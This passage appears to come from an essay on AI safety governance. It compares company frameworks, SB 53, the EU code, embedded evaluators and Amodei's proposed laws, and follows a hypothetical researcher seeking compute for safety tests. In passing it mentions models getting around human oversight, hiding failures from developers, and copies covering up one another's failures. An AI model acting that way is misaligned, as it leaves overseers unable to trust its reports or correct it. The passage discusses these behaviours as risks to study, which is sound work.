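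OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the new framework covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight. Such internal use could plausibly include a model that hides failures from its developers. An employee should check which of the two documents contains a promise before relying on the legal protections for reporting a breach of it.

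California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes that in every 11 minutes or so, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than one fine. The company can also rewrite its framework and publish a justification, or lobby for a different law. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was clearly better than no bill.

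### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are independent experts who work inside an AI company with much of the access an employee has. In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Work has begun at both companies, but METR's staff are limited in what they can see at Anthropic and were limited in what they could share from OpenAI's pilot.

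An evaluator can notice things that a published report leaves out. She could ask why a team stopped a study, compare the answer with the team's compute requests, and talk to the people who wanted to continue. But these voluntary arrangements don't give her the authority to restore the study's compute. She can influence the company by persuading executives or, if her contract allows enough disclosure, by publishing a critical assessment.

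METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports but affirmed its conclusion that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. Criticism like this could help a researcher who wants to test a weak step in the company's argument.

The companies still have to settle who pays evaluators and how to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic gave itself until 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' work, covering funding, access and independence. Meanwhile, each company can narrow an evaluator's access or end a voluntary arrangement.

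### What Amodei wants governments to require

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed making these checks law. He listed five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to control the pace of development. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. According to Mathur, regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

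Such a law could create much more demand for safety research than a voluntary framework. If a regulator could block training because the evidence on hidden failures was too weak, executives would have a strong reason to fund the coding test. But they might fund only what the regulator asked for, much as Anthropic's old three-month rule encouraged frequent tests over better ones.

Amodei also proposed that a significantly more capable model should not contribute to research on future models for 60 to 90 days. If the company cleared the model for internal use on the fourth day, safety researchers would have 56 to 86 days before capability researchers could use it for that research. The coding test needs about three weeks of compute, which would fit in that period but not in the ten days left under Anthropic's own 14-day trial. But other uses of the model could still take the chips the test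 needs.

None of these proposals was law when Amodei made them, though Anthropic had already begun to apply some of the measures voluntarily.

### The four questions applied

| Arrangement | Names a resource? | Who can check? | What follows a breach? | Can those it binds change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, roadmap and risk reports | "Sufficient resources", with no amount | Staff, the trust and outside reviewers | Investigation, correction and updates to the board | Yes, with board approval |
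| OpenAI's safety cases | No | OpenAI, and outsiders it gives access to | No outside penalty | Yes, until a law requires them |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No | The committee, and state attorneys general for the restructuring terms | The committee can require protections or halt a release | Not easily |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Investors can read the prospectus, but not the trust agreement | The trust can replace some directors | Perhaps, if founders and employees act together |
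| EU code of practice | Staff, money, information and compute, with no amounts | The European Commission | Possible fines under the AI Act | No, but a company can leave the code |
| California's SB 53 | No | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies can rewrite their frameworks if they publish reasons |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators, within their access | Criticism, if they may publish it | Yes, while they are voluntary |
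| Amodei's proposals for law | No | Regulators and licensed testers | Blocked training, internal use or release | Not by themselves, if enacted |

Suppose the researcher has finished the coding test and wants to know whether several copies of a model cover up one another's failures. She needs another 32,256 chip-hours and the same two colleagues, but no framework, roadmap or law requires this study.

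The EU code is the only arrangement in the table that might help her get the compute at this stage. The code covers the risk of losing control over AI, so if her manager is responsible for that risk, the company must give the manager's team appropriate resources. But if the team has 100,000 chip-hours and its required tests use 80,000, the remaining 20,000 are too few for the new study, and the company can argue that it has already provided resources for work on loss of control.

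OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are unlikely to hear about a proposal this small. An embedded evaluator might, especially if she asks staff which risks nobody is studying. She could point out the gap to executives, but they would still decide whether to fill it. A waiting period would give the researcher time with the new model, but it wouldn't provide any chips.

Her position improves if she can first show the behaviour in a small model. At Anthropic, the next risk report would have to consider the result if it affected the company's assessment of misalignment. At OpenAI, a safety case that relied on copies of the model checking one another would have to address it. If the evidence were serious enough, the committee could demand protections before a release, and executives would have a reason to fund the larger study. Until then, she needs a manager to let her use some of the team's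 spare 20,000 chip-hours for the small version.
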